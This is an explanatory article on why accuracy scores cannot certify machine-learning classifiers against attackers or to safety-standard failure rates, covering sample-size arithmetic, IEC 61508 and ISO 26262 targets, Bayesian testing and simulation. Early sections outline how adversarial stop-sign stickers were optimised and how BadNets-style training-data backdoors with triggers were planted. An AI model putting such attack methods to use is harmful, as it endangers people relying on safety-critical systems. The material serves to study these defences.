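# Why test and training accuracy cannot certify machine learning models against attackers, and what safety standards would require

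## What test and training accuracy measure, and what an attacker changes

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To build a program that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs, an engineer collects thousands of photographs, labels each with the right answer, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the internal numbers of a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the labels. A model that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of categories is a classifier, and the usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly.

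Classifiers of this kind are now used in cars, factories and hospitals, where manufacturers have long had to show that equipment fails rarely enough to be sold. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, argue that accuracy is a poor way to show this. They write that test and training metrics guide almost all machine learning research but "would require billions of samples to meet industry standards". They also object that training a model takes hours or days, while finding an input that defeats it takes seconds. The first objection applies even without attackers, and unlimited test data would not answer the second.

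### Training, validation and test data

In Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, the glossary gives the usual division of the data. The training set is what the algorithm fits the model to. The validation set serves for comparing versions of the model and for choosing its hyper-parameters, the settings that the engineer fixes by hand, such as the number of layers. The test set stays out of all this, and the engineer uses it to measure how the finished model does on inputs it has never met. (Usage wobbles. Some researchers say "validation set" for the data they keep until last.)

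Training accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on new data because a large model can memorise its training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training standard neural networks on images whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The labels had no relation to the images, yet the networks reached zero training error, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On test images they did no better than chance. They also reached zero training error when random pixels replaced the images.

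The result contradicted an older theory, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out, in which networks that do well on new data must be restricted to a limited set of simple functions. Such a set could not fit noise, so training on random labels should have left errors on the training set, but it did not. The same network can have a perfect training score and be either excellent or worthless on new data.

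Within limits, test accuracy is a much better measure than training accuracy. Suppose inputs and their true labels come from a probability distribution D, and the model is wrong on a random draw from D with probability p. If the engineer draws n test samples independently from D and the model gets k of them wrong, test accuracy is 1 − k/n, and its expected value is 1 − p. Test accuracy therefore estimates how often the model is right on random draws from D, but only under two conditions.

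One condition is that future inputs come from D as well. According to Meyers, the method's central assumption is that performance on the test data will carry over to all unseen data. This assumption fails even without an attacker. A camera in use is exposed to dust, lens flare and failing components that the test photographs may not show, and Meyers concludes that test results overstate performance in the field.

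The other condition is that nobody used the test set to make choices. Suppose a team builds twenty models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone spreads the scores by about one percentage point either way. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score close to 92% on average, so the team will report about 92% for a model whose true accuracy is 90%. To avoid this, teams choose between models using a separate validation set and keep the test set for the final measurement. The same problem is why Meyers and colleagues speak of needing new test samples for every change to a model, since a test result describes one fixed function and retraining produces a different one.

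### Altering the input: evasion

An attacker chooses the input instead of drawing it from D. Altering the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output is called an evasion attack. Road signs have been the standard example since Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put stickers on a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They had built two classifiers, with test accuracies of 91% on a set of American signs and 95.7% on another set of signs. Black and white stickers made the first classifier label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, the label the attackers had chosen, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Against the second classifier, stickers worked in 80% of stationary conditions and 87.5% of video frames.

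An optimisation algorithm searched for a pattern that would push the classifier towards the chosen wrong label, on average, over many views of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. One penalty discouraged large changes, and another discouraged colours that a printer could not reproduce. A mask kept the pattern on the face of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background. To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. They then ran it again with the mask limiting the pattern to the areas where those changes had clustered. They shaped the result to look like graffiti, which drivers ignore.

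Such a result means little without its threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, what he can change and what he wants. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the classifier completely (a white-box attack), can change only the surface of the sign, and wants one particular wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the system but not look inside it, and may be far less successful.

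Many threat models also set a perturbation limit, the largest change the attacker may make. In the notation of Meyers and colleagues, an altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε\*, where x is the original, the bars stand for some measure of distance, and ε\* is the limit. The changes an attacker can make depend on the measure as much as on the limit. A limit on the number of changed pixels permits a few drastic changes, while a limit on straight-line distance also permits a faint change to every pixel. Neither measure describes a sticker on a stop sign well, because the sticker drastically changes a patch of the image and is plainly visible, yet does not make people doubt that the sign says stop.

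Later work suggested that the attack could be even simpler. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), a single well-placed sticker, plain black or white, made a classifier mislabel signs, with up to 90% confidence in the wrong label. That experiment used Street View photographs and an academic model, though, and real cars turn out to be harder to attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Its threat model was an outsider who designs the pattern against a public model and hopes it transfers to a system whose workings only the company knows. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but certain functions in certain cars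 failed every time.

Part of the explanation lies outside the classifier. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the camera might detect it. If it works 90% of the time and the moments are independent, it works at all ten of ten moments with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory makes faking a sign easier, since one false detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks with this memory included, some that had claimed success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Fooling the classifier therefore does not always fool the car. But the road tests covered old attacks by an outsider, so they do not bound what a better-informed attacker could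 do.

### Tampering with the training data: poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds crafted samples to the training data so that the trained model has a fault he designed. (*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST also counts samples planted in data that a model uses at run time as poisoning.) The hardest fault to test for is a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

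Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked out the case of a customer who pays someone else to train a road-sign model. The customer is careful. She keeps back a set of labelled images that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, pastes a small picture the size of a Post-it note on each stop sign, relabels these copies as speed-limit signs, and trains on the lot. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers:

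| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the trigger that it labels as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Backdoor: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who chose by test accuracy would prefer the flower network to the honestly trained one. Testing on more clean photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because they do not contain the trigger. The backdoor also worked on a real sign. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. After they adapted a backdoored network from American to Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than its honestly trained counterpart, and 61.6% when the trigger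 was present.

It is less certain how exposed real companies are. In Gu and colleagues' simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) considers a company where outsiders can reach only 1% of the data, which is too little for most academic attacks, and points out that nobody knows how many companies let outsiders reach any. Attacks of both kinds have occurred in practice, but the share of companies affected is unknown. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 proposed defences against backdoors, found that researchers had tested the vast majority only against dated attacks in which the attacker controls the training labels.

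### How prepared companies are

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries were already hardened against adversarial attacks. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause errors. None chose physical attacks such as stickers, perhaps because none made cars or drones.

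Awareness of these attacks has since grown. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026, 19% of them in industrial manufacturing and automotive. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness, more than named any other threat. On a separate question about attacks that use AI, 52% of security and risk leaders named adversarial attacks and 52% named data poisoning. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) explains that respondents ranked their top five, so these figures measure relative worry, and a company that ranked poisoning first could still be fairly well defended against it.

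Practice has changed too, though less clearly. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier, while roughly a third had no process for it. But an assessment can be a questionnaire to the supplier, and the figure doesn't measure how many organisations attack their own models. *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, a report by the vendor Kiteworks, reports that 18% of organisations worldwide do so regularly, as do 7% of manufacturers, or two of the 27 in the sample.

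### Safety, security and three meanings of "certify"

Mud on a stop sign can make a model produce the same wrong output as a sticker. Engineers treat the mud as a safety problem, because safety concerns accidents, and the sticker as a security problem, because security concerns intent. Each field has its own standards. Meyers points to IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and software systems, and to the ISO/IEC 27000 series for information security. An engineer can estimate how often mud appears by looking at enough signs. But an attacker decides where to put a sticker and will choose a place where it works, so counting the stickers on last year's signs would not predict what next year's attacker will do.

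The word "certify" causes more confusion because three groups use it differently. To a manufacturer of braking systems, it means that an assessor has examined the design, the development process and the test evidence, and has approved the product under a safety standard. To a statistician, it means using test results to bound a failure rate, for example by showing with 95% confidence that the model errs on fewer than one random input in a thousand. To researchers who study attacks, it means a mathematical proof about a single input, for example that no change within the perturbation limit to a particular photograph of a stop sign can alter the model's output.

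Having one of these certificates does not provide the others. A proof about a thousand photographs does not cover the next photograph the camera takes. A statistical bound covers random inputs but not inputs an attacker chooses. An assessor may refuse a product with excellent test results because nobody can explain how its makers controlled changes to the software. The billions of samples in Meyers and colleagues' claim come from using a statistical bound in place of approval under a standard. A manufacturer who wants that approval and has only a test set would need a statistical bound as low as the failure rate the standard allows.

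## How many test samples it takes to show that failures are rare

A safety standard might allow a component to fail on at most one input in a thousand. The most direct way to show that a classifier meets such a limit is to test it on inputs drawn at random from the conditions it will work in, and reject it if it gets even one wrong. A short calculation gives the number of inputs this zero-failure test needs.

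### The zero-failure test

If a model fails on each random input with probability p, it gets through n independent inputs without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p makes n large enough that a model with failure rate p would pass with probability at most 1−C:

(1−p)ⁿ ≤ 1−C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1−C)/ln(1−p). For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so n is about −ln(1−C)/p, which is 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Models with failure rates above p are even less likely to pass, so a pass is also evidence against those higher rates.

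A test with 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is p or higher. The chance that a model which passes has a failure rate below p may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

| Failure rate to exclude (p) | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | At most one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 470 |
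| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last column is for a test that tolerates one failure. A model with failure rate p passes it with probability (1−p)ⁿ + np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, and reducing that to 5% takes about 4.7/p samples, over 50% more than the zero-failure test. But a model whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit passes the one-failure test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-failure test. The tester has to choose between the two in advance. If the tester starts with the zero-failure test, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4.7/p samples, a model exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead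 of 5%.

Several standard academic test sets contain 10,000 images. A perfect score on one of them shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Perfect scores are also rare. A model that gets 99% of the images right has made 100 errors, which shows only that its failure rate is below about 1.2%. Testing on more images would estimate the failure rate more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

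### A worked case: missed stop signs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues worked through a fuller example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). A car's camera component has to recognise stop signs, and the dangerous failure is missing one without warning the rest of the car that the answer may be wrong. They set the limit for such failures at 0.002, or one sign in 500, and asked for 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 test images, all showing stop signs, the component passes if it has fewer than 149 such failures. A component exactly at the limit would have 200 on average.

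A test that allows no failures needs only about 4,600 images for the same confidence. But a component that misses one sign in 1,000, half the rate the limit allows, would pass that test only about 1% of the time, while it would almost always pass the larger one. Many of the images in a large test are needed to avoid rejecting acceptable models.

Kläs and colleagues then dropped their simplifying assumptions. Suppose 0.1% of the labels are wrong. In the worst case every wrong label hides a miss, so the true failure rate could be 0.001 higher than the measured one. That is half the limit, so to pass, the component must now miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149. By the same reasoning, no test can demonstrate a failure rate lower than the share of wrong labels. To show a rate of one in a million, the testers would have to know that fewer than one label in a million was wrong.

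Kläs and colleagues also allowed for use outside the intended conditions. The component is meant for German roads, but the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can collect a representative sample of all such cases, so they counted every one as a failure. If these cases make up 0.05% of use, the maximum failure rate allowed in the test falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. The maximum is higher if the component warns when it is in doubt. If it flags 85 out of 200 misses as doubtful, the testers can cautiously assume that it flags about 30% of misses, which raises the maximum to 0.0021.

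### What else breaks the formula

The formula applies to independent samples, and video frames are not independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second during a ten-second approach takes 300 pictures of the same sign in the same light. If the model either reads a given sign throughout the approach or misses it throughout, 100,000 frames amount to about 333 samples. A perfect score then excludes failure rates above 0.9%, whereas 100,000 independent images would exclude rates above 0.003%. Dependence does not always matter this much. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands on a system in use matters little when failures are rare, though Zhao and colleagues want more conservative studies of its effect.

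The samples must also match the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives in use, because a classifier's error depends on the mix of inputs. Zhao, Banks and colleagues define this error as the total probability, under the operational profile, of all the inputs the classifier gets wrong. They note that it equals the probability of failure on demand, the measure IEC 61508 uses for equipment that acts only when called upon.

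Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on cats and dogs picked at random there is 90.7%. Both testers' errors come from the mix of pictures, so testing a million pictures in the same proportions would not correct them.

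A system can have an acceptable average failure rate and still fail too often for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which is the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. If the limit must hold for each group, each group needs its own full-sized test.

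Choosing between models on the test set, which inflates accuracy scores, also undermines a zero-failure test. Suppose a team tests twenty models at 95% confidence, and each has a failure rate exactly at the limit. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one model will pass. The team can correct for this by demanding 99.75% confidence for each model, which doubles the number of samples, but only if it fixed the list of models before seeing any results. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, go further and reject fixed test sets for certification altogether. They argue that if the set stays the same, nobody can rule out that information from it has reached the training process, perhaps only through what the engineers remember. They want testers to draw fresh random samples after training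 has finished.

A retrained model needs a fresh test set too, so a company that updates its model monthly and wants to exclude a failure rate of one in a million needs three million new labelled samples a month. Skipping the retest is unsafe even when the update only corrects a known error. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and they see no way to rule this out except a long run without failures after the repair.

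### Why image datasets are not random samples

A tester could avoid most of these problems by drawing images at random from the operational profile, but almost nobody does. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) observe in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that the makers of image datasets usually choose a list of categories, decide how many pictures each should have, and fill them from search engines or their own cameras. Statisticians call this quota sampling. Opinion pollsters have used it too, and its results differ from those of good random samples on whatever the quotas do not control. Even with quotas for weather and time of day, a dataset filled from search engines cannot include photographs that nobody uploaded.

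Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of the measured accuracy:

error² = E[ρ²] × (N−1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images the model could meet, n is the number in the dataset, and σ² is the variance of the model's correctness over all N images, which is at most 1/4. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the dataset and whether the model gets it right. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average, and the error shrinks as n grows. In a quota sample, ρ is unknown and can't be estimated from the dataset alone. If ρ takes its largest possible value, n cancels out of the formula, so a bigger dataset does not guarantee a smaller error.

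They give the example of a dataset that contains half of all possible images, with ρ at about 0.1. Its accuracy figure would be only as reliable as one from 100 random images. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was only as reliable as a random sample of ten.

The half-of-all-images example is not a requirement, though, because ρ cannot be as high as 0.1 when the dataset is a tiny fraction of all images. A worst case also does not show that any particular dataset is far off. For evidence of that, Goldman and Tsotsos rely on experiments. In one, researchers rebuilt two well-known test sets by the original collection process, and existing classifiers did much worse on the new versions.

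Goldman and Tsotsos accept some exceptions. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and, if its X-rays change little from year to year, treat them as a random sample of its future ones. To apply the result to a neighboring hospital, it must also assume that the two hospitals' X-rays are alike. A carmaker could similarly pick moments at random from its own fleet's recordings to get a fair sample of where that fleet has driven. So the objection is strongest against datasets gathered from the internet. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that evaluators should examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy, but they do not show that this could establish a failure rate either.

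### The same problem in aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, applies this arithmetic to software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. That is one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. If the software handles ten inputs a second, it may fail on at most a fraction 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them.

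They examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In their example, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take 340,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Showing that two particular versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing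 that one version almost never fails.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from about a million years to 1.3 years. This partly helps image classifiers, since a computer can classify stored images much faster than a camera captures new ones. But fresh images with correct labels are scarce, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

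Littlewood and Strigini calculated how well a period without failures predicts future reliability. For an observer with no other knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software for its strictest grade, while another states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

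*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used human drivers as the benchmark for self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Putting that rate into the zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the test would take longer if anyone died. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

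The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but a company with that many driverless cars on public roads would have released them before showing that they were safe. The result also holds only if the car and the way it is used stay the same. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defends the conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Most proposals for reducing the mileage add other evidence.

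### Starting from prior evidence

A manufacturer usually knows something about a system's failure rate before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets it express its belief about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update that belief as results come in. When failures are rare, the test data provide little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. Engineers asked for a complete distribution tend to pick one for mathematical convenience and add assumptions they can't defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below this value". Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

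We can calculate the savings from their theorem. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before any road test, that their car's fatality rate is a hundredth of the human rate. Then 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they are only 50% sure, they need 273 million miles, which saves almost nothing. If they are 10% sure, they need 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make the testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

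A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion if the lowest rate that the engineers consider possible is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, as in one of Zhao, Salako and colleagues' illustrations. In the least favourable case, the engineers were 90% confident that the car was almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that belief.

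So the reduction in testing is justified only if the initial 90% belief is. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing that belief on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. These need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For the neural network itself, Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose deriving the belief from evidence gathered at each stage of development, but they leave parts of this derivation as open problems.

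A development method's good track record gives only limited confidence in its next product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. A success here is a product that actually reached the required failure rate, and for most methods nobody has collected the data to show that.

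### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers can also reduce the number of samples they need by concentrating them where the model is most likely to fail. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the operational profile into parts, tests each one separately, and weights the results by how often each part occurs. Importance sampling works on individual inputs. The tester draws difficult inputs more often than they occur in operation and gives each failure a correspondingly smaller weight.

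Suppose a model fails only in fog, fog makes up 1% of driving, and the limit is one failure per million inputs. The failure rate in fog must then be below one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 foggy images to show instead of three million random ones. But this calculation assumes that the model never fails in clear weather, and establishing that by testing would take about three million clear images, which removes the saving. It also assumes that the 1% figure is correct. If fog actually makes up 2% of driving, the true failure rate could be twice what the test appears to show. Nessler and colleagues accept this kind of reweighting only with a precise mathematical argument for the individual application.

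### Simulation

Zhao, Salako and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, and none had ended in a death, the total would have been 36 times Kalra and Paddock's requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but wrote that the doubt then moves to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. For a self-driving car, the simulator must produce dangerous situations about as often as real roads do and trigger the same errors in the model. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out an important cause of accidents, only comparing it with real driving can reduce that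 chance, no matter how many miles are simulated.

Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show. They also objected to readers who attributed one to them, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much someone is willing to spend.

### Modelling the operating domain

Wiesbrock, who works for a software testing company, has proposed a way to make test sets representative. The tester begins with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur where the system will work, with its properties and relations. For an automatic train, it covers tracks, signals, weather and people near the line. The tester then adds how often each property occurs and how some properties depend on others, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm uses this information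 to calculate the probability of every combination of properties, and the tester draws test cases according to those probabilities.

The method does not reduce the number of samples needed for a given claim. One of Wiesbrock's formulas gives that number when the true failure rate is expected to be half the limit. For at most a 5% risk of passing a bad model and at most a 5% risk of rejecting one this good, the formula gives about 32 divided by the limit, ten times as many samples as the zero-failure test. The extra samples are needed because a model this good would pass the zero-failure test only 22% of the time. The method can still reduce the work of collecting samples, because a tester can reweight existing labelled images to match the modelled frequencies, although this changes the confidence level, or generate the test cases in a simulator.

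All this depends on the model of the domain, which must have a complete ontology and correct frequencies. Errors in either carry over into the estimated failure rate. Every case within a class of situations should also be about equally likely to make the system fail. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly ever achieve this systematically, and recommends making the classes as fine as practical because a rough model of the domain is better than none. That is reasonable for ordinary variation in weather or lighting, but a class called "stop sign, daylight, dry" could contain both a clean sign and one with a sticker that an attacker designed to fool the system, and the second is more likely to cause a failure.

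## What failure rates industry standards set, and where "billions of samples" comes from

How many samples a manufacturer needs depends on the failure rate it has to exclude, and safety standards set very different rates for different equipment. The general standard, IEC 61508, first appeared in 1998 and grew out of the effort to use programmable controllers safely in safety systems. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that many engineers in the 1980s doubted whether these controllers should replace simple relays, partly because a software fault can stay hidden for years until unusual operating conditions trigger it. Several industries have built their own standards on IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition is still in use.

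### The two scales of IEC 61508

The targets apply to safety functions, which are complete protective actions, such as sensing that a tank is too hot and opening a relief valve. A safety function therefore always involves hardware as well as software. The company analyses the risk, decides how reliable the function has to be, and assigns it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

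If the function has to act at most once a year, it counts as low-demand, and the standard limits the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. For functions that act more often or all the time, such as the brakes of a car, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both scales:

| SIL | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
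|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last row includes lower figures because the standard does not let anyone claim that a SIL 4 function fails less than once in 100,000 demands. For low-demand functions, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the same targets as risk reduction, so a SIL 4 function should cut the risk it guards against by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

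The hourly limits are 10,000 times smaller than the per-demand limits, mostly because the units differ. A function that acts once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years. That is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, close to the hourly limit for SIL 4. A function that acts more often has more chances to fail each hour, so it must fail on a smaller fraction of demands to meet the same hourly limit.

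### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the version for road vehicles, has grades from A to D, with D the strictest. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), which compares approximate targets across several industries, lists 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for grades B and C and 10⁻⁸ for grade D. These match the hourly limits for SIL 3 and SIL 4, respectively. In ISO 26262 they are targets for hardware.

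To choose a grade, engineers rate how badly a fault could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. An airbag that goes off by itself is grade D, and failed brake lights are grade B. Lohn expects automation to push some systems into higher grades because the driver will have a smaller role in keeping control.

In aviation, the most critical systems may fail at most once in a billion flight hours. Goldman and Tsotsos give a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for the whole aircraft and 10⁻⁹ for each key component. A hundred components each failing at the maximum rate would together reach the limit for the aircraft.

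A classifier doesn't necessarily have to meet the failure-rate target of the function it serves. Lohn explains that engineers can build a grade D function from two grade B components if the components are properly independent. A car might combine a camera with a radar so that it misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do. The engineers then have to show that the two rarely fail together, which Butler and Finelli found hard to do for separately written programs.

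### From hours to decisions

Suppose a classifier makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and every error is a dangerous failure. SIL 1 then allows one error in 3.6 billion decisions. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as many clean samples without an error, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. For SIL 4 it takes 1.1 × 10¹³. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the corresponding operating times for IEC 61508, and the rest of the table follows from them:

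| Target | Operation without failure | Decisions, if every error is dangerous | Decisions, if one error in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, continuous | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 4, continuous, or ISO 26262 grade D | 300 million hours (34,000 years) | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Aviation, most critical systems | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

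The last column shows how much depends on the share of errors that are dangerous. A car that mistakes a maple for an oak has made an error but put no one at risk. But to use that column, the manufacturer needs evidence that only one error in 1,000 is dangerous.

Low-demand functions need far fewer samples. For example, a camera might watch a chemical plant, where fires happen less than once a year, and shut the plant down if it sees one. The dangerous failure is missing a fire. Showing that the camera meets SIL 4 would take about 30,000 independent recordings of fires, with the camera detecting every one, and SIL 1 would take 30. The camera also processes hundreds of thousands of frames a day without a fire in them, but these don't count because they are not demands. The hard part would be finding 30,000 recordings that resemble the fires this plant might have.

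Many uses of classifiers fall between these extremes. A hospital system that reads two scans an hour acts far more than once a year, so IEC 61508 would limit its dangerous failures per hour. If every error were dangerous, testing for SIL 1 would take 600,000 scans and testing for SIL 4 would take 600 million.

The number of samples also depends on how the tester counts them. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, note that operating time is the number of trials divided by the sampling rate. Doubling a camera's frame rate therefore doubles the required number of images but not the required hours. If the tester counts objects instead of images, and the car meets a new object every ten seconds, SIL 1 requires about 110 million samples instead of 11 billion. A failure in this count means misreading an object throughout the encounter.

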